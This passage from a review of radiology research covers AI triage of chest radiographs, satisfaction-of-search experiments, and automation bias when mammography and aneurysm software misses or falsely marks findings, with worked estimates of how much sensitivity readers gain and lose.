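Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Identification of Normal Chest Radiographs*, studied filtering at a prevalence closer to that of routine practice. They used chest radiographs from 5,887 adults who had health checks at three South Korean centres and a CT scan within a month. Radiologists used the CT scans and medical records to identify patients with findings that needed follow-up, and three other radiologists checked whether those findings were visible on the radiographs. At least one of the three saw an abnormality in 405 radiographs (6.9%).

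The software, another Lunit product, gave each radiograph a score from 0 to 100. Filtering with a cut-off of 10 would have removed 2,354 of the 5,482 normal studies and 14 of the 405 abnormal ones. That would have left 391 abnormal studies among 3,519, raising the prevalence from 6.9% to 11.1%. A more cautious cut-off of 5 would have removed 1,082 normal studies and five abnormal ones, raising the prevalence to only 8.3%.

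The software kept all 18 visible lung cancers and all 15 visible cases of tuberculosis at both cut-offs. At the higher cut-off, it removed 14 abnormal studies. Seven came from patients whose doctors had considered them clinically normal, and showed findings such as small scars or benign nodules. The other seven included one case of pneumonia and two of bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways.

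Nine readers then interpreted a random sample of 480 of the radiographs, 28 of which were abnormal. The readers were three chest radiologists, three general radiologists and three physicians from other specialties. They read all 480 without AI and then, at least four weeks later, with AI prompts.

| Readers | Sensitivity, unaided | Sensitivity, with prompts | Specificity, unaided | Specificity, with prompts | Specificity, simulated filtering |
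|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiologists | 76.2% | 75.0% | 84.6% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| General radiologists | 69.0% | 66.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| Other physicians | 72.6% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 84.2% |

The paper also reports results for reading with filtering, but there were only two reading sessions and nobody read a filtered list. Every reader's sensitivity with filtering is identical to their unaided sensitivity, which is what results from taking the unaided readings and changing the answer to "normal" for every study the software would have removed. In this sample the software would have removed 188 of the 452 normal studies and none of the 28 abnormal ones, so filtering could only eliminate false alarms. The higher specificity is therefore not evidence of how people behave when their list changes.

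The figures support the prediction that the normal studies left after filtering are the harder ones. The three chest radiologists raised 209 false alarms in 1,356 unaided readings of normal studies. Filtering would have removed 57 of these false alarms, 42 of them from a single radiologist. The false-alarm rate was 10% on the normal studies the software would have removed and 19% on those it would have kept. With the same decisions, the radiologists' specificity would therefore be 81% on the filtered list instead of 85%.

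The comparison between prompts and filtering is also uneven, because the filter used all ten types of abnormality that the software can detect, while the prompts covered only nodules or masses, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumothorax. Yoo was an employee of Lunit. The paper states that 28 abnormal studies are too few to judge filtering. Filtering lost none of the 28, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 10%.

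### The direction and size of the short-term effect

These experiments make it more likely that readers of a filtered list will at first miss fewer of the cancers on it and raise more false alarms. Evans and colleagues and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues both found fewer misses at high prevalence, and the experts in the hip-fracture experiment also became more willing to report an abnormality. The main contrary evidence is the reanalysis of confidence ratings by Gur's group, but those readers were not deciding whether to recall anyone. None of the experiments found that a higher share of abnormal studies made radiologists overlook more disease, but none had radiologists work through a list that software had filtered.

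The size of the effect is much less clear, because both mammography experiments compared routine work with a list in which half the cases were cancer. Assuming that the threshold moves by the same amount each time the odds of cancer double gives a rough estimate. The false-alarm rates in Evans and colleagues' experiment imply a total shift of about 0.2 on the model's scale, while the odds rose 99-fold. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, the shift was about 1.7 and the odds rose roughly 200-fold, assuming an original prevalence of 0.5%. Each doubling would then lower the threshold by 0.03 to 0.22.

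For the original readers in the Swedish data, a single doubling of prevalence would raise sensitivity from 61% to between 63% and 69%, and false alarms from 1.6% to between 1.7% and 2.7%. The upper figures apply only if prevalence caused the whole shift, which is unlikely because the experiment and the clinic differed in many other ways. The effect would be even smaller if thresholds shifted with the percentage-point change in prevalence, as they did in Caruso and colleagues' pooled experiments.

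Without feedback, however, readers don't know how many of the cases were cancer, only how often an image looked suspicious. *How one block of trials influences the next* estimates that perhaps 5% to 10% of screening mammograms have a finding that needs more tests, ten or more times the share with cancer. If filtering removed half of the list but none of the mammograms with such findings, their share would double to between 10% and 20%. A radiologist would notice that sooner than a change in the cancer rate, and might respond to it more strongly than the estimate suggests.

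Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out that the shift should also work in reverse. A radiologist who knows that a batch contains almost no cancer may want stronger evidence before reporting a finding. Where low-scoring studies get only one reader, as in the MASAI trial, there would be no second reader to catch what that radiologist misses.

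## Experiments on whether one marked finding hides another

If software draws a box around one abnormality, the reader may be more likely to miss another that it left unmarked. Radiologists wrote about misses of this kind in the 1960s, long before they had such software. They called the problem "satisfaction of search" because they thought readers felt satisfied after the first finding and stopped looking.

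### Adding a nodule to the same radiograph

A radiologist who reports one abnormality and misses another may have missed the second only because it was hard to see. *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment that rules this out. The researchers took chest images with natural, or "native", abnormalities and made a second version of each by adding a simulated lung nodule elsewhere in the image. Readers interpreted both versions, but the researchers measured only how accurately readers detected the native abnormalities, which were identical in the two versions.

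Readers detected the native abnormalities less accurately when the image also contained a nodule. The drop in average AUC was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all responses into one ROC curve (p = 0.08).

The comparison includes readings in which the radiologist overlooked the nodule or noticed it last, and these probably make the effect look smaller. Psychologists who later studied the same problem with simple shapes tried counting only the trials in which people found the easier target first. In *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of both fields, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) explain that this exaggerates the effect. People tend to find the harder target first when it happens to be easy to see, so excluding those trials leaves the ones in which that target is unusually hard to see.

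### Why readers miss the second abnormality

A reader may fail to report a second abnormality because they never look at it, look at it without recognising it, or notice it and decide that it isn't worth reporting. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists as they read ten chest radiographs with and without an added nodule. The radiologists looked at the area around a native abnormality (one already in the radiograph) for an average of 9.4 seconds when they missed it in an image with a nodule, and for 9.5 seconds before reporting it in an image without one. Failure to look evidently did not cause the misses.

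In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) asked 20 readers to describe aloud what they were looking at in 58 radiographs and to list the abnormalities they would report. They wanted to separate failed recognition from faulty decisions. A reader who mentioned a suspicious spot but didn't report it had made a decision about it, while one who never mentioned it had probably not recognised it. Most of the misses were failures of recognition. But talking aloud seems to have made the readers more systematic, because the nodules no longer reduced the AUC. The researchers found a smaller effect only in cases where a reader detected the native abnormality in one version and missed it in the other, so their conclusion about the cause is based on the few remaining misses.

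The original idea that readers stop searching too early fell out of favour partly because the Iowa group found that radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, point out that these totals include the time spent examining and reporting the first finding, so readers could still have spent less time searching for anything else.

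Hollingworth and colleagues tested this with faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Sixty members of the public found 58% of the hard-to-see faces when these appeared alone, but 48% when the picture also contained an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for about 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had already found the easy one, excluding the time spent reporting it. Those who kept searching longer after a first find tended to show a smaller drop in detection. Among 18 radiologists, detection of the hard faces fell from 69% to 50% when an easy one was present.

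This is good evidence that stopping early can cause such misses, but it doesn't show how often that happens in radiology. The pictures were not medical, and everyone had to average 30 seconds or less per picture. The radiologists used nearly all of their time, so the limit may have pushed them to stop once they had found something.

Readers may miss a second finding for reasons other than stopping their search early. Adamo and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it, possibly because they no longer had to keep it in mind. In other experiments, people were better at finding a second target that resembled the first. None of these experiments involved prompts, but the results suggest that a prompt could make a second finding easier to miss by keeping the first in view or by leading the reader to look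 for similar findings.

### Perfect prompts did not cure the effect

Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested whether prompts could help radiologists find other abnormalities, since a radiologist who doesn't have to hunt for the nodule might have more attention left for the rest of the image. Sixteen readers interpreted 57 chest radiographs twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the radiographs had native abnormalities of various kinds. Simulated CAD prompts marked every added nodule and nothing else.

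As intended, readers reported more nodules with the prompts than in an earlier experiment without them (49 against 43, p < 0.01). However, the AUC for native abnormalities was still lower with the nodule than without it (0.65 against 0.68, p < 0.05 on a one-tailed test for a drop). A two-tailed test would double the p-value, so the evidence for this drop is fairly weak on its own, although it agrees with the earlier experiments.

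The nodule and its prompt always appeared together, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.65 reflects both of them, and the nodule alone had caused a fall in the earlier experiments. Isolating the prompt's effect would require readings of the same nodule images with and without it. Berbaum and colleagues instead compared the size of the fall with that in their earlier work and found no detectable difference (p = 0.52). The prompts therefore did not eliminate satisfaction of search, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused or worsened it. It also had too few readers to rule out a modest effect of the prompts in either direction.

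One result does hint at a harmful effect. Readers with prompts had a stricter threshold for reporting native abnormalities than readers in the earlier work, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the prompted readers may have searched less for abnormalities the prompts did not cover. The two groups were in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the stricter threshold.

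### From lost accuracy to reluctance

In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the design of the early film experiments with 64 digital radiographs and 20 radiologists. Adding a nodule no longer made the radiologists less accurate at detecting other abnormalities (p = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities (p < 0.001). They spent about as long on the images with nodules as on those without. A reanalysis of the group's older data found both the loss of accuracy and the same reluctance, which the original papers had not recognised. Berbaum and colleagues don't know why the loss of accuracy disappeared, but suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible.

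Krupinski, Berbaum and Schartz found the same pattern in tired radiologists in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. Without an added nodule, the radiologists reported about 39% of the native abnormalities and raised false alarms on about 10% of the images that had none. With a nodule, these figures fell to 33% and 5%. In the equal-variance model of signal detection theory, the separation between normal and abnormal images is about 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it. The nodule therefore did not make the radiologists worse at telling normal from abnormal images, but they required stronger evidence before reporting anything else.

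A patient whose second abnormality goes unreported is affected the same way whether the radiologist failed to recognise it or was reluctant to mention it. Across many patients, however, greater reluctance also reduces false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000 patients with a nodule had another abnormality, then at Krupinski and colleagues' rates, the radiologists would miss six more of these abnormalities because of the nodule but raise 45 fewer false alarms among the other 900 patients. Avoiding 45 unnecessary scans may matter more than six missed rib fractures, but it would matter far less than six missed cancers.

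### Two experiments with chest CT

Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, had 18 trainee radiologists read 70 chest CT examinations with and without added nodules. Half of the examinations showed subtle native abnormalities, meaning ones already present before nodules were added. In a second experiment, 14 more trainees read a revised set in which the native abnormalities were more obvious. In both experiments, the trainees missed more native abnormalities when nodules were present but also raised fewer false alarms, and the AUC did not change.

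The trainees also searched the rest of the scan less. According to Hollingworth and colleagues' account, the trainees spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on the others. The total time hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the reduction. This supports the view that incomplete search contributes to misses on CT, even if the eye-tracking results make it a poor explanation for misses on chest radiographs.

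*Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) reversed the roles, using subtle lung nodules as the test abnormalities and other kinds of abnormality as the additions. Fifteen residents and fellows read 51 chest CT examinations, 24 of which contained nodules, with and without the additions. This time there was no satisfaction of search. The trainees may have found too few nodules even without the additions for another abnormality to make much difference. They did much better in a separate session in which nodules were the only abnormalities.

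In another session, the trainees reread the examinations with the added abnormalities, this time with simulated CAD prompts for the nodules. They detected nodules much more accurately and were no worse at detecting the other abnormalities, which they also found faster. This experiment tests prompts more directly than the 2007 one, because the same people read the same scans with and without them.

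However, the trainees had already seen the scans before the session with prompts, and their familiarity could have hidden a small harmful effect of the prompts. The added abnormalities may also have been too obvious to miss. If readers find nearly all of the other abnormalities with or without prompts, an experiment can't show that prompts draw attention away from them. The more worrying case is a subtle abnormality that the reader would find only by searching the whole scan.

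### A large breast mass on a lung scan

Radiologists can also miss an obvious abnormality because they are looking for something else. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, asked 50 radiologists, about half of them trainees, to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm on a series of chest CT scans. The final scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, which was visible on 17 of its 66 slices. When asked afterwards, 33 radiologists (66%) said the scan had shown no signs of breast cancer. Fifteen (30%) had missed the lymph nodes. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced radiologists or specialists in chest imaging did better.

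Another 30 radiologists looked at the same scan with a list of possible findings, which included a breast mass, and ticked those they saw. Only one missed the mass, so it was easy to see for someone looking for it. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a broader search, though, because the list named the finding that the first group had missed.

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, define inattentional blindness as failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on another task. Williams's radiologists were counting nodules and had no reason to expect a breast mass. In satisfaction of search, readers know that there may be more to find, but the first finding impairs their search. The two effects are hard to separate completely in Williams's study because the scan also contained 11 lung nodules, and marking them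 may have used up time and attention. Hults and colleagues add that any radiologist who noticed the lymph nodes first might have looked for other surprises or stopped looking.

This experiment did not involve AI. The researchers used an explicit instruction to narrow the radiologists' attention, whereas a radiologist reading with AI prompts is still responsible for the whole image. The experiment shows that experts can miss something large when their task is narrow, but not that a box around a nodule narrows the task in the same way. A weaker instruction may have less effect. Hults and colleagues describe a later experiment by Williams's group, in which radiologists were told that the patients whose abdominal scans they would read were either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but found about as many abnormalities in the other one.

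### Current software and several findings

The Iowa experiments used simulated prompts that marked only nodules. Current deep-learning products can mark several kinds of abnormality, and they make mistakes. Conti and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented patient who has a suspicious mass in her left breast. An ultrasound report and the AI both point to the mass, and the radiologist sees it, stops searching and misses a small cluster of calcifications in the right breast. The example is plausible, but the ultrasound report alone might have caused the same miss.

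Reader tests of deep-learning software have often not measured whether one marked finding hides another. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* summarises a test in which AI raised three radiologists' sensitivity for suspicious lung nodules from 69–86% to 89–94%, with slightly more false positives. This result doesn't show whether the radiologists became better or worse at finding other abnormalities, such as fractures.

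The South Korean test of chest radiographs by Yoo and colleagues came closer to testing whether one marked finding hides another, because the prompts covered only some of the abnormalities readers had to look for. Sensitivity barely changed, but a reader who reported the marked finding and missed an unmarked one could still have classified the radiograph correctly. Measuring satisfaction of search requires scoring each finding separately.

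### Would marking more kinds of finding help?

If readers mostly overlook what the software leaves unmarked, marking more findings is an obvious remedy. Schartz and colleagues' results support this, since prompts greatly improved the detection of nodules with no measured drop in the detection of other findings. Radiologists also miss other kinds of findings that broader software could catch. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 radiographs with their existing radiology reports, and radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant findings missing from the reports: 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four consolidations.

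A rough calculation suggests that software with broad coverage would probably reduce the total number of misses, but that a small extension of coverage could increase it. With a nodule present, Krupinski's radiologists reported about 33 of every 100 other abnormalities. If software marked half of those 100 and radiologists reported 80% of the marked ones, they would report 40, which is more than 33 even if they missed every unmarked one. If the software marked only a fifth, they would report 16 marked ones at the same rate, and the total would fall below 33 if their detection rate for the unmarked ones dropped from 33% to less than about 21%.

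The total doesn't show which abnormalities remain. Developers train software on findings common enough to supply many examples, so the unmarked ones are more likely to be rare or outside the part of the body under examination, like the breast mass on the lung scan. Trafton Drew, who co-authored that experiment, makes a similar point in the University of Utah's press release about it, *Missing the radiological forest for the trees*. He says AI has a limitation like the radiologists' because it is only good at detecting what people have taught it to detect.

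More marks also mean more false ones. In the check of 25,104 radiographs, the software found a discrepancy between image and report in 5,289, or about 150 for each missed finding that the radiologists confirmed. Another radiologist reviewed these discrepancies afterwards, but if the prompts appeared on the screen, the person reading the image would have to review them. A false mark might also cause satisfaction of search. Hollingworth and colleagues note that such misses are especially serious when the first finding is a false alarm and the missed one is cancer.

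Software that checks for more types of findings also changes what a reader can infer from an unmarked area. An unmarked rib is not evidence about fractures if the software checks only for nodules, but if it also checks for fractures, the missing mark is evidence that the rib is intact. The reader then has good reason to require stronger evidence before reporting a fracture there. This reduces false alarms when the software is right, but makes the reader less likely to catch the fracture when it is wrong.

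## Experiments in which the software misses the abnormality

Most tissue that the software leaves unmarked is healthy, so a reader who takes a missing mark as a sign of healthy tissue will usually be right. To learn what happens when the software is wrong, researchers collect images in which it missed an abnormality and compare how often readers find the abnormality with and without the software.

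### Missing prompts in the CAD era

Researchers at University College London had 50 British readers interpret 180 mammograms with and without prompts from computer-aided detection (CAD) software, and found no significant average effect on sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to know how readers behaved when the software missed a cancer. Because the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the earlier trial, they assembled 60 new mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and selected the cancers so that the software missed 20 of them. It placed no prompts on some of these 20 mammograms and marked only the wrong areas on others.

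Twenty readers from the earlier trial (twelve radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician) interpreted the new set with prompts. The researchers did not want them to notice that the software had become much less reliable, so they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the earlier sets. On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer and did especially badly on the cancers without a correct prompt.

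This surprised the researchers, who had not planned to compare readings with and without prompts. The cancers might simply have been hard to see, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to interpret the same mammograms without prompts. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for the ones the software had not marked.

The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers at random. However, 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without them. If radiologists are the stronger readers, this imbalance favoured the group that did worse, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

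In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial, in which every reader had interpreted every mammogram with and without the software's prompts, in random order. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without prompts, and each reader's ability by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For the 44 weaker readers, prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. For the six best readers, prompts lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7 points).

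These two effects amount to about 32 extra detections and 13 lost ones among 3,000 readings of cancers, so an average over all readers and cancers could easily hide them.

The loss among the six best readers is uncertain. The researchers drew the boundaries between groups after looking at the data, and people who do best in one session tend to do slightly worse in the next by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that chance mattered little because readers with higher ability scores did not have significantly higher sensitivity, but the p-value for that relationship was 0.08, so this is weak evidence. The result is a good reason to test skilled readers separately, but it does not prove that prompts harm them most.

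### Laboratory searches for rare cancers

Few radiologists have time to read thousands of images for an experiment, so psychologists have studied the effect of missing marks with simpler tasks and other participants. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe reported two experiments in which people looked for a letter T among Ls, a task that needs no medical training, while computer marks pointed out some of the targets. People missed unmarked targets more often with the marks than without them in one experiment, but not in the other. In both, people with the marks searched less of the image, so a narrower search does not always lead to more misses.

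Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested laboratory volunteers, not radiologists, with 24 people in each experiment. They edited pictures of masses into real mammograms. In the low-prevalence sessions, 2% of the images contained a cancer. Some experiments added a simulated CAD system that drew a red box around 60% of the cancers. For another 20%, the box appeared elsewhere in the image, and for the remaining 20% there was no box. The volunteers knew that the box could be wrong or absent.

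In one pair of experiments, volunteers looked for a single cancer they had studied beforehand. In another pair, they looked for a range of cancerous and benign masses. The table gives the share of cancers they missed at low prevalence.

| | One known cancer | A range of masses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment without CAD | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| CAD, box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| CAD, box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
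| CAD, no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |

When there was one known cancer to find, volunteers using CAD missed it in images without a box more than twice as often as volunteers working without CAD. CAD did not reduce misses overall. The total miss rate with CAD, weighting the three kinds of image by how often they occurred, was 11.5%, slightly above the 10.2% without it.

With a range of masses, the total miss rate for cancers fell from 20% without CAD to about 10% with it. Volunteers also reported masses in about 36% of the normal images, compared with 13% without CAD. This greater willingness to report a mass could have hidden a tendency to trust the absence of a box, so that missing boxes seemed to do no harm. In the equal-variance model of signal detection theory, the separation between cancers and normal images was about 2.0 without CAD and 1.4 for the images without a box. This rough calculation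 from group averages suggests that the volunteers had become worse at judging unmarked images.

Some of the extra misses may have come from using the box sensibly. In the experiment with one known cancer, 6.4% of the images with a box contained cancer, but only 0.5% of those without one did, so volunteers had reason to want stronger evidence of cancer when there was no box. Only the misses that this caution doesn't explain count as automation bias. Anyone who looked straight at these cancers could easily recognise them, which suggests that many volunteers stopped looking too soon.

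The effect depended heavily on prevalence. When half of the images contained the known cancer, volunteers missed only 1.7% of the cancers without a box. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) also found, in an artificial task modelled on screening mammography, that simple marks did more harm to the detection of unmarked targets when targets were rare. Interactive CAD did not cause this harm in that experiment.

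If radiologists behave in the same way, a test set with many cancers will underestimate how much they rely on the absence of a mark when they work in the clinic. However, the volunteers usually decided within about two seconds, whereas a radiologist reads a screening mammogram for much longer and is responsible for the patient.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists simulated suggestions and told them they came from a newly developed AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

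Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Dratsch said in Imaging Technology News (2023) that he had not expected the advice to affect highly experienced radiologists.

These falls are larger than the harm wrong advice would cause compared with no advice. The radiologists did not read the mammograms without suggestions, so each fall combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. If very experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time on their own, for example, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points instead of 37. Also, a wrong BI-RADS category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

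Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave considerable weight to the system's advice. Ten correct answers were enough to establish its credibility. Radiologists using a real product could form a view of it over months, and might come to trust it more than these participants did or learn where it tends to fail.

A 2026 experiment in Milan also gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that the researchers examined how often radiologists changed their decisions after seeing the advice, and that the radiologists followed it in about a third of cases. Counting changed decisions isolates the effect of the advice better, because it excludes errors the radiologists had already made. The result is hard to compare with Dratsch's, though, because that experiment measured correct ratings.

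*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite error, in which the software marks something harmless. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 MR scans of blood vessels in the brain. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark from a commercial AI product. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, and the researchers varied which scans had AI support in each session.

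The AI's effect differed with the readers' experience. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots. With the AI, that fell to 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the AI. With only three readers at each level, differences between individuals could explain part of this pattern.

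The AI also raised the sensitivity of the least experienced readers from 69% to 100%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to withhold the software from them, but it shows that unnecessary follow-up scans can accompany the extra detections.

Many of the Munich readers said they were not very worried about aneurysms that the AI might miss, because they assumed its developers had tuned it for high sensitivity. They saw their job as rejecting false marks. A radiologist with this attitude would be good at that but poorly prepared to find an aneurysm the AI had not marked. The experiment could not test this, because Kim and colleagues selected scans with correct or false marks, not scans in which the AI had missed an aneurysm.

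### Fourteen missed cancers and ten British readers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real AI product, made by Lunit, on cancers it had missed. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with the Lunit software, which marked areas it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

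The researchers chose the mammograms to include many AI errors. The software had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer and 6 were normal. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the p-value as 0.002. That is about the smallest value the exact version of the researchers' test can produce with ten readers, so if they used that version, every reader did worse with the AI.

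On the 14 false alarms, normal mammograms in which the software had marked something suspicious, the readers' median specificity still rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie describes one in which the AI placed three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman before they saw the marks, but only two did after. The low scores may have reassured them. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that readers handled the false marks well. Even with the AI, however, the median reader recalled about 60% of these healthy women.

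A reader who became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session would also miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. In the equal-width model, the improvement on the false alarms corresponds to raising the threshold by about 0.5. If readers had raised it that much for every mammogram, their sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. General reluctance could therefore explain up to 20 of the 32 points, although the AI might have caused that reluctance.

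This is harder to settle because, as in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment with Lunit's software, the reading with AI always came second, and no control group read the mammograms twice without AI. Still, a drop of this size among experienced readers is hard to attribute entirely to repetition, and it agrees with what Alberdi and colleagues found with different readers and older software.

#### Where the readers looked

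On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. The difference is less than one fixation in a 25-second reading, which seems too small to explain why the typical reader lost four or five of the 14 cancers. However, the average covers the whole image, so it could hide a larger change around the cancer. Measuring how long each reader looked at the cancer would help to separate failures to look at it from decisions to dismiss it.

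Accounts of the experiment disagree about why the average fixation became slightly shorter with the AI, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes the drop to the cancers the AI missed, while the researchers' abstract attributes it to the AI's false alarms. Hall quotes Taib and colleagues as describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks, which supports the abstract. So readers seem to have made fewer fixations when the AI missed a cancer and shorter ones when it raised a false alarm. Correct AI results did not change their fixations.

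#### A test set in which the AI was no guide

Trusting the software was unusually risky with this test set. The software classified 20 of the mammograms as negative, and 14 of those (70%) showed cancer. Of the 40 it classified as positive, 26 (65%) showed cancer, so a negative result was no evidence that a woman was healthy.

A negative AI result is much stronger evidence against cancer in a screening clinic than in this test set. In the example based on Milch and colleagues' figures, only about one in 660 studies below the stricter threshold showed cancer. The British readers may have demanded stronger evidence in studies that the AI marked negative, which is reasonable in a clinic but would have made them miss far more cancers in this test set.

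The result still matters because it estimates how much worse readers perform when the AI misses a cancer, but it doesn't measure their overall performance with AI. The readers who used the AI in the experiment also had limited experience with such software, and other products may affect readers differently.

### Better accuracy with a narrower search

Gommers and colleagues (2025) measured overall performance in the eye-tracking experiment that Wolfe discussed in his editorial. According to RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer. They were more accurate overall with AI support, but there was no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time.

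*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* defines breast coverage as the share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a point where the reader's gaze settled. AuntMinnie reports that average coverage fell from 11.1% without AI to 9.5% with it, while the time spent looking at the cancers rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. The AI apparently did not slow the radiologists down.

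Looking at less of the breast did not harm detection in this experiment, but if the software flagged all or nearly all of the cancers, as Wolfe thought possible, radiologists had hardly any to find by themselves. The results are therefore compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, since a radiologist who concentrates on marked areas can do better when the marks are nearly always right and much worse on the rare cancer that the software does not mark.

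*Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the research, adds that radiologists looked at more of the breast before they switched on the marks, then concentrated on the marked areas. The researchers also found no significant difference in how often readers failed to look at a cancer, failed to recognise it or decided against reporting it. But the study included 75 cancers and the AI missed few of them, so the researchers would have had trouble detecting a change confined to the ones it missed.

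### How much extra detection would cancel the loss?

Even a large loss on the cancers that AI misses could be worth accepting if readers found enough additional cancers among those it marks. Let m be the share of cancers that the software misses, L the number of percentage points by which readers' sensitivity falls on those cancers, and G the number by which it rises on the others. The overall change in sensitivity is

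(1 − m) × G − m × L

The gain and loss cancel when

G = m × L / (1 − m)

In a 2025 analysis of 1,097 breast cancers, Lunit's software missed 154, or 14%. Suppose readers' sensitivity for the missed cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Out of every 1,000 women with cancer, the software would miss 140, and readers would find about 45 fewer of those cancers than they would unaided. Their overall sensitivity would fall by about 4.5 points. To make up for this, they would have to find 45 more of the 860 cancers the software marked, a gain of about 5.2 points in sensitivity for those cancers.

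Such a gain is possible only if readers were missing enough of the marked cancers before. In Milch and colleagues' comparison, radiologists working without AI found 88.6% of all cancers. If they found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, as the British readers did, they must have found about 91.5% of those it marked. They could then gain at most 8.5 points there, and to break even they would have to catch about three-fifths of the marked cancers they had been missing.

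The next table repeats the calculation for the two thresholds in Milch and colleagues' comparison, as reported by Imaging Technology News. The software missed 6.0% of cancers at the looser threshold and 25.6% at the stricter one. The loss on cancers the software missed is 32 points in every row.

| Cancers the AI misses | Overall loss | Gain needed on marked cancers | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
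| 6.0% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points | 10.3 points |
| 14.0% | 4.5 points | 5.2 points | 8.5 points |
| 25.6% | 8.2 points | 11.0 points | 5.3 points |

With the stricter threshold, readers could not make up the loss even if they found every marked cancer, but with the looser one they would need to catch only about a fifth of the marked cancers they had been missing. This supports Taib and colleagues' advice that manufacturers prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks.

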